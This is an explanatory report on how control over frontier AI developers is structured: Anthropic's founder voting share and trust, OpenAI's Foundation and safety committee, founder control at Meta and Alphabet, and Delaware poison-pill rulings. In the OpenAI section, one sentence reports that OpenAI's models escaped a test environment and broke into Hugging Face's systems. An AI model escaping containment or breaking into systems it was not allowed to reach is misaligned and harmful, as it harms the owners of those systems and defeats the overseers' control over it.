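The founders' control becomes more concentrated before the trigger ends it. At the start, four founders have to agree on how to use the 50.1%. With three founders left, two can direct it indefinitely. If the Class F share keeps its votes during the countdown, one remaining founder could direct all of its votes for up to 540 days. The deadlock rule is a partial check when two founders remain, because either can pass a decision to the Class A holders by refusing to agree.

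A trigger designed to limit concentration would reduce the founders' votes as they left. If their 50.1% fell by a seventh of its original size with each departure, six founders would have 42.9% and three would have 21.5%. But a single resignation or death would then end their majority. Anthropic's version prevents that, and is better understood as a succession plan than as a limit on how few people can control the company.

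Control would then pass largely to another small group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to mostly run the company indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. The trust has seats for five trustees, so if they decide by majority, three people would choose most of the board.

### How the trust gained its seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created Class T stock for the trust at the close of a funding round and tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees, who choose their successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that the trustees must consult the company on certain key matters and that an agreement gives them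 access to its information and resources.

The trust gained its power through an earlier control trigger. It could elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Charter language quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* sets one milestone at the date the board determines that the company has achieved $6 billion in "Total Funds Raised". A commenter there cited press figures putting the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024, though the charter may count funds differently.

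A cumulative total doesn't fall, so later losses couldn't take the company back below the threshold. The weakness was that the board had to recognise that the company had reached the milestone, and the directors making that decision were about to lose control of the board. An alternative trigger set by date helps, because nobody can dispute that a date has passed.

Older charters also gave the trust advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter as it stood shortly before the listing, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The share-transfer rule measured ownership, but its only consequence was a warning to the trust, which then had to act through the directors it had elected. The Transfer Approval Threshold set the stockholder vote needed for changes affecting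 the trust.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. That power seems indirect, because Popular AI reports that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

### The trust's present seats

The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four of the directors. At the end of October 2026, three of those four seats were filled, by Reed Hastings (a co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former chief financial officer of Microsoft) and Vas Narasimhan (the chief executive of Novartis). loops inferred by elimination that Liddell was the trust's choice. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

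The trust therefore had the right to elect a majority of the board but had chosen only half of its six members. The pre-listing charter let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule has survived, Dario Amodei has the deciding vote whenever the trust's three directors oppose the other three. The trust can end this situation by filling the empty seat.

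The tie-breaking rule also suggests that the trust's directors didn't all resist the founders' new majority. Amodei had an obvious conflict of interest, because the share would give him and six colleagues 50.1% of the vote. Without a tie-break, a board of six could have approved the share only if at least one of the trust's directors supported it.

The trust cannot freely fill all four seats. One of the four is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of the company's employees.

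Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but The Standard reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects a majority of the board. That exemption allows a founder to help decide whether one of the trust's choices goes to an employee vote.

### Who can override the trust

Accounts of who can overrule the trust appear to contradict each other, partly because they concern different powers. One is the power to abolish the trust or change its rules. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders do this without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised the company for leaving the details of these provisions unclear.

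This supermajority is reportedly 85% of the shareholder vote. If that means 85% of all votes, including Class F, the founders would have 50.1% from Class F plus their quarter of the Class A votes, and would need about 60% of the remaining Class A votes. If only Class A counted, they would need 80% of the votes held by others. Under both readings, the founders could block a change because they would have more than 15% of the vote, but they couldn't make one alone.

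loops found no provision in the pre-listing charter that allowed shareholders to override the trust. The charter allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary common shares, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a separate document. The lack of an override in the charter is therefore compatible with an 85% rule elsewhere, though neither account establishes that the figure still applies after the listing.

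Mowshowitz makes a different claim, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The rule on the designated director is a plausible explanation. The founders' votes elect three directors. If the nominating committee rejects the trust's nominee and the employees side with the founders, the trust has chosen only three directors. The founders' three and a designated director acceptable to the staff would then form a majority of four.

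This would let the founders outvote the trust's other directors without abolishing the trust or needing any public shareholder's support. But the committee would first have to reject the nominee, and the designated director could still side with the trust after taking office. If employees can only reject a nominee and not choose another candidate, the trust could keep nominating people, and the seat might stay empty in the meantime.

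Employees may have another route through their Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries votes on "specified protections". If these protections include changes to the trust, the founders' Class F votes and the employees' Class E votes might together be enough to amend the trust's powers. The route through the designated director is better supported, because TechCrunch describes its steps.

Employees are not neutral judges, as OpenAI's staff showed when they supported Altman in 2023. An employee vote could still protect the company against a trust under hostile control, but it would do little to protect the trust against popular founders.

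As the trust's designers described it, the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can also go to court to enforce the trust agreement. This lets them make the trustees follow the rules, but not replace a lawful decision with one they prefer.

### Which agreements are public

Readers can check some of these rules in the original documents, but the most important text on the trust was still unavailable shortly before the listing.

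| Document | What it covers | Public status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate of incorporation | Share classes, board seats, charter amendments | Available from the state of Delaware |
| Registration statement, its drafts and the final prospectus | The company's description of its governance | Published through the SEC |
| Trust agreement | Trustees' duties and changes to the trust | Unpublished on 7 October 2026 |
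| Voting agreement | Possibly how the trust must choose directors | Unpublished on 7 October 2026 |
| Investors' rights agreement | Possibly further powers for a director chosen by investors | Unpublished on 7 October 2026 |

The dates come from loops, who thought Anthropic might release the trust and voting agreements as part of the listing. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The registration statement four days later revealed much more about how the trust and the founders share power, but it isn't clear whether the company has published the full trust agreement or Founder LLC's internal agreement. A prospectus can summarise both accurately and still omit a definition or exception that decides a dispute, such as the definition of an eligible founder, which determines when the exit trigger starts.

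### The company's reasons and the critics' answers

Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that directors need someone other than investors to hold them accountable when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. It says it wanted directors to have the right incentives to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit in such cases. The company defends the founders' majority by saying it believes the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says the rules for a future without Class F or Class T are meant to keep some flexibility if circumstances change.

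The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times. This reduces their personal gain from putting profit before safety, but also their personal loss from a bad decision. Their Class F votes don't depend on how many shares they own. Each founder has about 3.6% of Class A, so if all seven gave away 80% of those shares and the votes attached to them, they would own about 5% of the class and still direct 50.1% of the general vote.

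Protos objects that public shareholders have to trust that the founders are suitable, since they can't outvote them. Anthropic accepts this and warns buyers that they can't change the outcome of a general shareholder vote. While Class F lasts, the deadlock rule is the only part of the ordinary voting process that can give public holders the decision, and only when the founders disagree. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who could say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission, and cites OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a reason to worry. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could say no if they held a board majority throughout the dispute.

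Other critics worry that the guardians of a company's mission can have too much power. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the people protecting the mission of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do great damage to its owner, Unilever, and were hard to remove. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so public investors would have little recourse against poor trustees. The employee vote and the supermajority provisions partly answer this objection, but only by making the trust easier for insiders to overrule.

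Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is suited to its purpose even if it keeps its power, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership gives this view some support. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trust's areas of expertise, but 凤凰网 describes the four current trustees as a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. The trustees will choose the fifth member.

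## Governing documents at OpenAI and at founder-controlled developers

OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint the company's whole board, so new investors can dilute its stake without weakening that power. The arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that replaced its investors' capped claims on profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

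### The Foundation's power over the board

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and can also remove them, as long as it holds the special shares, called Class N. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up these shares. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or, except in some acquisitions, create other stock that votes on directors.

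Shareholders other than the Foundation have one way to act against a director. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, reports that the company's certificate lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If votes matched the stakes at closing and the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need 66.7 of their 74 percentage points, or about 90% of their votes, which they couldn't reach without Microsoft.

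Dilution makes it a little easier for the other shareholders to remove a director without the Foundation's votes. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, and removal would take about 86% of the other shareholders' votes. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

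The Foundation's limited independence is a bigger weakness, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also served on the Group's board. The agreements with the two states gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would serve only the Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September, with about a month left, that OpenAI hadn't named one and that the two directors added in July served on both boards. Not For Private Gain had warned in an earlier statement that the power to appoint and dismiss these directors would mean very little if they were loyal mainly to the business.

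The chief executive has also become harder to dismiss since the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), drawing on papers from Elon Musk's lawsuit, reports that dismissal now requires two thirds of the Group's nonemployee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With eight such directors, six would have to agree, so three could block it. The Foundation could replace directors who refused, but its own board would first have to agree to a public fight with the chief executive.

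### What the two attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general reviewed the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and the office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general also reviewed it because the state supervises charities that operate or hold assets there. Both conditionally agreed not to object to the plan, but did not approve it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California memorandum set out the conditions in similar terms.

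The conditions mainly concern safety. When the Group's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter chairs the committee and attends the Group's board meetings as an observer.

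The committee can therefore order a halt, but a person has to decide to do so, and a change of ownership doesn't trigger one. The conditions mention stopping releases and give the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions. The contract that defines this right is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run.

When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance.

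But the committee can act only on what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs, and no sign that the committee had its own staff.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation must also notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but the notice period allows time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. OpenAI can't terminate the memorandum alone because both sides must consent in writing.

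### Terms that change with ownership, control or value

The clearest automatic term is the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake at closing implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so if the number of shares stays the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion to meet that condition.

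The further the price exceeds the target, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI hasn't published the number or the formula. In one common design, the holder of a warrant over N shares receives

N × (P − K) / P

shares, where K is the set price and P is the final price. If K were ten times the starting price, the Foundation would get a third of N when the final price was fifteen times the starting price, and half of N when it was twenty times.

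The warrant replaced a cap on investors' returns, which also depended on value. Frazier (2025) explains in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that the cap was a fixed multiple of what investors had put in, and that any profit beyond it was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI defended dropping the cap by arguing that it had suited a world with one dominant developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, but not a world with many.

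Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias the safety committee. The group describes the target as a tenfold rise within 15 years, but OpenAI's description suggests that only the price at the end of that period counts. That would weaken the objection, because the Foundation would earn nothing from a reckless early release that later damaged the company. The Foundation would still gain from a very high valuation, as it does from its ordinary shares.

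The Foundation appoints the board whether or not it gets extra shares through the warrant, so the warrant does not change who controls the company. The extra shares might, however, make it harder for others to remove directors.

Under a second term, the Foundation would lose its appointment and approval rights under the memorandum if it gave up its Class N stock. This works like a control trigger, except that the Foundation's board has to set it off deliberately. The memorandum doesn't provide for the rights to be restored.

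None of the terms in the two states' published conditions is triggered automatically by a new controlling shareholder. If a fund bought 51% of the Group's ordinary shares from existing investors, it couldn't appoint any directors, and it would need another 15.7% of the vote to remove one. The Foundation would have to consent to a merger or a sale of the business, and if it planned to consent to a change of control, the 21-day notice would apply. But the share purchase itself might not require anyone's consent.

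The certificate itself may contain another rule. In *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, Donovan mentions "compliance-oriented ownership restrictions" in the 30-page document but gives no threshold or consequence. The phrase could refer to a limit on large holders or to something much more routine, such as a restriction on who may legally buy unlisted shares.

OpenAI is therefore well protected against an outsider who buys shares, but much less so against a group that gains influence over the Foundation's directors. No published term takes effect if, for example, most of those directors leave within a year.

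### The Musk bid and the search for a defence

In February 2025 OpenAI was planning to give up much of this protection. Its December 2024 proposal would have turned the business into an ordinary public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit to run charitable projects in fields such as health and education. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and ran a competitor, xAI, made a bid while that plan was pending.

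Musk's lawyer announced the offer on 10 February. Mathews (2025) reports that the group's letter of intent offered $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets, with a deadline of 10 May. The backers included Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital and 8VC. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *'OpenAI is not for sale'*). Musk's lawyers had said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion.

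Under the existing structure, the board had good reason to refuse the offer. Nobody could take over the nonprofit by buying its shares, and its directors had no duty to accept the highest price. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the board had a strong case for refusing but couldn't ignore what the offer implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. If OpenAI paid the nonprofit much less than a bidder had offered, regulators would want to know why.

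Once the conversion was complete, however, a bidder could have gone directly to the shareholders. Four days after the rejection, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that executives were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. These could have let it resist a hostile bid and overrule other investors after the conversion. OpenAI was considering this defence only after it had received a bid.

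In May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October the Foundation received its Class N rights. It is unclear how much the bid contributed to this outcome. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Delaware also credited the attorneys general. The bid may also have increased the Foundation's stake, though pressure from the states could explain the increase equally well. In January 2025 a stake of about $30 billion was reportedly under discussion, which Not For Private Gain put at 9% to 19% of the company. The Foundation eventually received 26%.

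Being late did little harm here because the nonprofit still had the power to refuse and OpenAI hadn't finished converting. Adding a special class would have been much harder for a company that had already listed ordinary voting shares, since the bidder might already have owned some of the votes needed to approve it. Not For Private Gain also points out that special rights adopted against a raider can entrench the people already in charge. If the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the business, Class N would chiefly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

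### The lawsuit and the delayed listing

Musk also asked a court to undo the restructuring, award up to $134 billion in damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026).

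The jury answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to keep it a charity. Musk said he would appeal. The appeal that International Business Times reported in July (*Musk-Altman Feud Latest*) was in xAI's separate trade secrets case.

A stock-market listing is more likely to change the governing documents soon. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and said the process might take a while. In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman thought it was a bad time to go public. Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

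Companies often rewrite their share classes when they go public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a public listing. The Foundation would have to approve any amendment that singled out Class N for worse treatment, and California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to a material reduction in its own rights. Most of the directors deciding for the Foundation would also have taken part in the decision to list the Group.

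### OpenAI's triggers based on AI progress

OpenAI has also made two commitments that depend on how close someone is to AGI. The first is in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

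Keeping the promise would be a kind of halt, and it would reduce the number of competitors in a race. It would also leave fewer independent developers, which could worsen concentrated control. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. The agreements with the states require the Group to publish the charter, but the promise isn't in the Group's certificate, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival meets the condition, and a leading developer is unlikely to want to conclude that it has lost.

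The second commitment was a contract term that originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. The board could therefore have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from the company's most valuable product by declaring AGI, which gave both companies a strong interest in the definition. The October 2025 agreement made an independent panel responsible for verifying AGI. It also extended Microsoft's access through 2032, including to models that the panel had verified as AGI, as Fortune (2025) reports.

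The two companies have since renegotiated again. Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* describes new terms that let OpenAI form alliances with Amazon and Google, but doesn't mention the panel, so the panel's present role is unclear. The history of the clause is still useful to anyone drafting a control trigger. The clause let one party declare that a threshold had been met, to the other's great disadvantage, and it lasted only until the two had to bargain over something else.

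### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold their power through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for Class A shares. The most important automatic term generally converts a Class B share into a Class A share when it is transferred, with exceptions for purposes such as estate planning. This stops a founder from selling the extra votes to an outsider with the shares, but it doesn't limit what founders can do while they keep the shares.

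Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, whose 2024 annual report describes two further thresholds. Class B shareholders have a separate vote on any change of control until their shares first carry less than 35% of the total vote. When Class B shares fall below half of the total vote, the board becomes staggered, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, and some amendments to the governing documents need a two-thirds vote.

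If b is the Class B fraction of all shares, its fraction of the votes is

10b / (10b + 1 − b) = 10b / (1 + 9b)

This falls to one half when b is 1/11, or about 9.1%, and to 35% when b is about 5.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore keep control after the sale of a great many shares. The terms that take effect below one half make the board harder to replace just as other shareholders gain a majority. They protect the company from a sudden takeover, but also protect directors whom Zuckerberg chose while he controlled the vote.

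According to Meta's annual report, Zuckerberg would keep his votes if his employment ended, and on his death his shares would go to whomever he has named. The report does not specify whether those recipients would still have ten votes a share.

In April 2016, Meta, then called Facebook, proposed to give every shareholder two new non-voting Class C shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg had pledged to give away nearly all his shares, and the plan would have let him dispose of two thirds of his economic stake without losing any votes. In return, the company proposed that his Class B shares would convert to Class A if he no longer led it, with an exception for a period in government office.

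Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016, when Zuckerberg already held most of the votes. Other investors sued, arguing that he was getting a valuable benefit at their expense. In September 2017, days before the trial, Facebook dropped the plan, including both the Class C shares and the founder-departure trigger. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and keep control for many years without the new shares.

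Because of the withdrawal, the investors avoided a plan that would have separated Zuckerberg's votes even further from his wealth, but they lost the only proposed term that would have ended his control when he left. Once Zuckerberg no longer needed the Class C shares, he had no reason to offer the departure clause.

Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, by together holding just over half of the votes. Under Alphabet's certificate, Class A and Class B vote together as one class, including in elections of directors, so no board seats are reserved for public shareholders. Page and Brin kept their votes when they gave up their executive posts in December 2019, because departure doesn't convert their shares.

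According to Google's 2004 prospectus, a founder's Class B shares convert when he dies, unless he has passed voting control to the other founder, who can then use those votes for nine months.

Alphabet's rule may temporarily give one founder both founders' votes before it reduces concentration. If each founder has 26 of every 100 votes and one dies after such a transfer, the survivor alone controls 52% for nine months. The dead founder's 26 votes then shrink to 2.6, the total falls to 76.6, and the survivor has about 34%.

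SpaceX, which now includes xAI, belongs in the same group because Musk controls it. Only SpaceX's charter and prospectus can establish whether his voting rights end if he sells his shares, leaves the company or dies.

| Developer and trigger | Consequence | Reset | Override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, then another 450 days | Founders lose their 50.1% of the general vote | A third founder becomes eligible within the 90 days; none reported later | Charter amendment, normally by board and shareholders |
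| OpenAI: Foundation gives up Class N | Its appointment and approval rights lapse | None stated | Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock |
| OpenAI: share price up more than tenfold after 15 years | Foundation gets more shares; control stays the same | None stated | Not established |
| OpenAI: new controlling shareholder | No automatic consequence in the states' published conditions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
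| Meta: Class B below 50% of votes | Staggered board and harder removal of directors | Not established | Zuckerberg's majority, with the board, before the threshold is crossed |
| Meta: Class B below 35% of votes | Class B loses its separate vote on a change of control | None | Not established |
| Meta: founder departs | None; the 2016 proposal never took effect | Not applicable | Not applicable |
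| Meta and Alphabet: sale of Class B shares | Ten votes become one | None | Exceptions for some transfers |
| Alphabet: founder dies | Ten votes become one, at once or after nine months | None | Founder can delay it by passing votes to the other founder |
| SpaceX, including xAI: sale, departure or death | Not established | Not established | Not established |

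## Court judgments on defences that act at an ownership threshold

Founders and boards can write almost any trigger into a company's documents, but if a large shareholder objects, a court decides whether it is enforceable. Delaware's judges have ruled on one kind of trigger, the poison pill, since the 1980s. Cases normally start in the state's Court of Chancery, where one judge hears company disputes without a jury, and can be appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court. The resulting law applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are Delaware companies, but not directly to SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

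### How a poison pill dilutes a buyer

A board can adopt a poison pill without asking the shareholders. The pill gives them one right for each share they own, attached to that share and almost worthless at first. McCormick (2021) explains in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* that once a buyer's stake passes the threshold, every other holder can use the rights to buy stock for less than it is worth. Some plans also let the board exchange each right for a new share without the holder paying anything.

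Suppose a pill has a 15% threshold and a buyer acquires 15 million of a company's 100 million shares. The board exchanges the rights, so the holders of the other 85 million shares receive one new share for each share they own, and the buyer receives none.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer's shares | 15 million | 15 million |
| Other holders' shares | 85 million | 170 million |
| Buyer's fraction of the company | 15% | 8.1% |
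| Price per share, if the company is worth $1 billion | $10.00 | $5.41 |
| Value of the buyer's stake | $150 million | $81 million |

The company is worth the same as before, so the other holders gain the $69 million that the buyer loses. At a developer worth $800 billion, a buyer who crossed a 10% threshold would see their stake fall to about 5.3% and lose about $38 billion. Few buyers would risk that, so boards rarely have to carry out the dilution.

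The board can override a pill by redeeming the rights, usually for a fraction of a cent each, until someone crosses the threshold, and sometimes for a short time afterwards. A bidder can get past the pill by persuading the directors to redeem it, or by persuading shareholders to elect directors who will. Delaware's law on pills depends heavily on the possibility of that election.

### What directors have to prove

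In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), an oil company fought off a bidder by offering to buy back shares from every shareholder except the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this but recognised that directors who resist a bid may be protecting their own jobs. It therefore required them to show that they had reasonable grounds for seeing a threat to the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to that threat.

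*Unitrin v. American General* (1995) made the test for a board's response to a takeover threat more precise. A defence fails if it is coercive (it forces a choice on shareholders) or preclusive (it leaves a challenger no realistic chance of winning a board election). A defence that is neither must still fall within a range of reasonable responses.

The court first applied the Unocal test to a pill in November 1985, in a case about the finance company Household International. No bid was pending when the board adopted the plan. According to Quimbee's *Moran v. Household International, Inc*, the plan would take effect if someone bought 20% of the shares or made an offer for 30%. This early version let Household's shareholders buy the bidder's stock at half price after a merger. McNeilly noted at the start of the court's opinion in *Moran v. Household International, Inc* that the Securities and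 Exchange Commission supported the challengers.

The court upheld the plan. In a passage that Wachtell Lipton sent to its clients two days later (*Share Purchase Rights Plans*, 1985), the judges reasoned that planning ahead might prevent managers from making poor decisions under the pressure of a bid. This is close to the main argument for automatic triggers. A pill can start the dilution automatically, but the judges also required the directors to reconsider it if a real offer arrived, under the same duties that applied when they adopted it.

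*Air Products v. Airgas* (2011) concerned how long a board could keep refusing a takeover offer. Air Products made a public offer of $60 a share for Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, in February 2010 and eventually raised it to $70 in cash. Airgas had a poison pill with a 15% ownership threshold and a staggered board of nine. Air Products won three seats in September 2010, but its nominees then agreed with the other directors that $70 was too low. Chancellor William Chandler let the board keep the pill. He thought it had served its purpose, because shareholders had had more than a year to learn what the company was worth, but he considered himself bound by the Delaware Supreme Court's earlier decisions.

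Airgas's poison pill stopped Air Products from buying control, and its staggered board stopped Air Products from quickly electing directors who would redeem the pill. Air Products gave up, and Air Liquide later bought Airgas for $143 a share. That price supports the directors' judgment about Airgas's value, but one case can't show that a board with the same power would usually be right.

### Versata v. Selectica: a threshold crossed on purpose

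In December 2008 the software company Trilogy and its subsidiary Versata deliberately crossed the ownership threshold in a competitor's rights plan, or poison pill. Hunton's *Use of NOL Rights Plan Affirmed by Delaware Supreme Court* describes this as the first time a rights plan was triggered in modern times.

The competitor, Selectica, had not made an annual profit since its listing in 2000, but it had about $160 million of past losses that it could use to reduce tax on future profits. US tax law restricts the use of such losses if more than half of a company's ownership changes within three years, counting only holders of 5% or more. Noble (2010) records in *Selectica, Inc. v. Versata Enterprises, Inc* that the change in Selectica's ownership had already reached about 40%. If large holders bought roughly another 10%, the restriction would be permanent. Selectica's existing pill, with a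 threshold of 15%, couldn't prevent this, because two buyers could each take 6% without triggering it.

Trilogy had won money from Selectica in patent disputes and had made several unsuccessful offers for the company. In November 2008 it disclosed a 5.1% stake and kept buying. Selectica's board cut the threshold to 4.99% and let existing holders above 5% add no more than half a percentage point. Trilogy stopped buying, and its founder, Joseph Liemandt, asked colleagues how much stock they would need to "ruin the tax attributes", which they calculated to be 23%.

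Trilogy then bought about 154,000 shares on 18 and 19 December, which raised its stake to 6.7% and triggered the pill. Liemandt testified that he wanted to hold the board accountable for adopting such a low threshold. Trilogy's finance chief said the purchase would add urgency to the two companies' discussions. He proposed that Selectica buy back Trilogy's shares, pay its debts to Trilogy early, end a licence with Sun Microsystems and pay another $5 million.

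The board had ten days to exempt Trilogy, if it concluded that the tax losses were safe, or to exchange everyone else's rights for shares. If it did nothing, each right would automatically let its holder buy $36 worth of stock for $18. The directors repeatedly asked Trilogy to promise to stop buying while they looked for a settlement (a standstill), but Trilogy refused.

On 2 January 2009 a committee of two outside directors chose the exchange, which doubled the number of shares held by everyone except Trilogy and cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7% to about 3.3%. Trading in Selectica's stock froze for a month. The committee also issued new rights to protect the company, because the exchange had used up the old ones.

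The automatic default would have been much harsher. At the frozen price of $0.69, $36 would have bought about 52 shares. If every other holder had exercised the rights, Trilogy's stake would have fallen to roughly 0.1%, but the holders would have had to pay more than $450 million, over 20 times what Selectica was worth. An adviser also warned the board that the new shares might cause the ownership change it was trying to prevent. The plan's drafters had fixed the consequence in dollars, and it made little sense once the share price had fallen below one dollar.

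The exchange cost Trilogy only about $650,000 at the frozen price, much less than the $5 million it was asking for. A pill's penalty depends on the value of the buyer's stake, not on what the buyer hopes to gain by crossing the threshold. Trilogy also used the deadline to pressure the directors. When a trigger has a waiting period, someone must decide by a known date and an opponent can pressure them, which automatic action is in theory meant to prevent.

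Trilogy argued that the tax losses were worthless because Selectica had never earned taxable income and had no plan for using them. Noble ruled that nobody could know their value in advance, and that directors could protect them if they acted reasonably and relied on expert advice. He also found little sign that the directors were trying to keep their jobs, since they had spent months looking for a buyer for the company.

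According to Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), the main issue on appeal was whether Selectica's pill and staggered board together made a successful election challenge "realistically unattainable". The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously found that they did not. Selectica's seven largest investors owned a majority of its stock, so a challenger with less than 5% could win by persuading a few of them.

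Selectica could defend its 4.99% threshold because tax law counts shareholders who own 5% or more. Bayard (2010), a Delaware law firm, points out that the judges did not approve 4.99% thresholds in general. No comparable fact establishes the percentage at which a shareholder in a frontier AI developer becomes dangerous, so a board that chose 5% for safety reasons would find that threshold harder to defend in court.

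### Williams: when separate shareholders count as one

The Williams Companies, a gas pipeline operator, adopted a poison pill with a 5% ownership threshold in March 2020, after its share price had fallen by about half. The directors knew of nobody trying to buy control. Charles Cogut, the director who proposed the plan, called pills "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance" and wanted to use one to stop shareholder activism for a year. Morgan Stanley told the board that only 2% of pills had thresholds below 10%, while 76% had thresholds between 15% and 20%.

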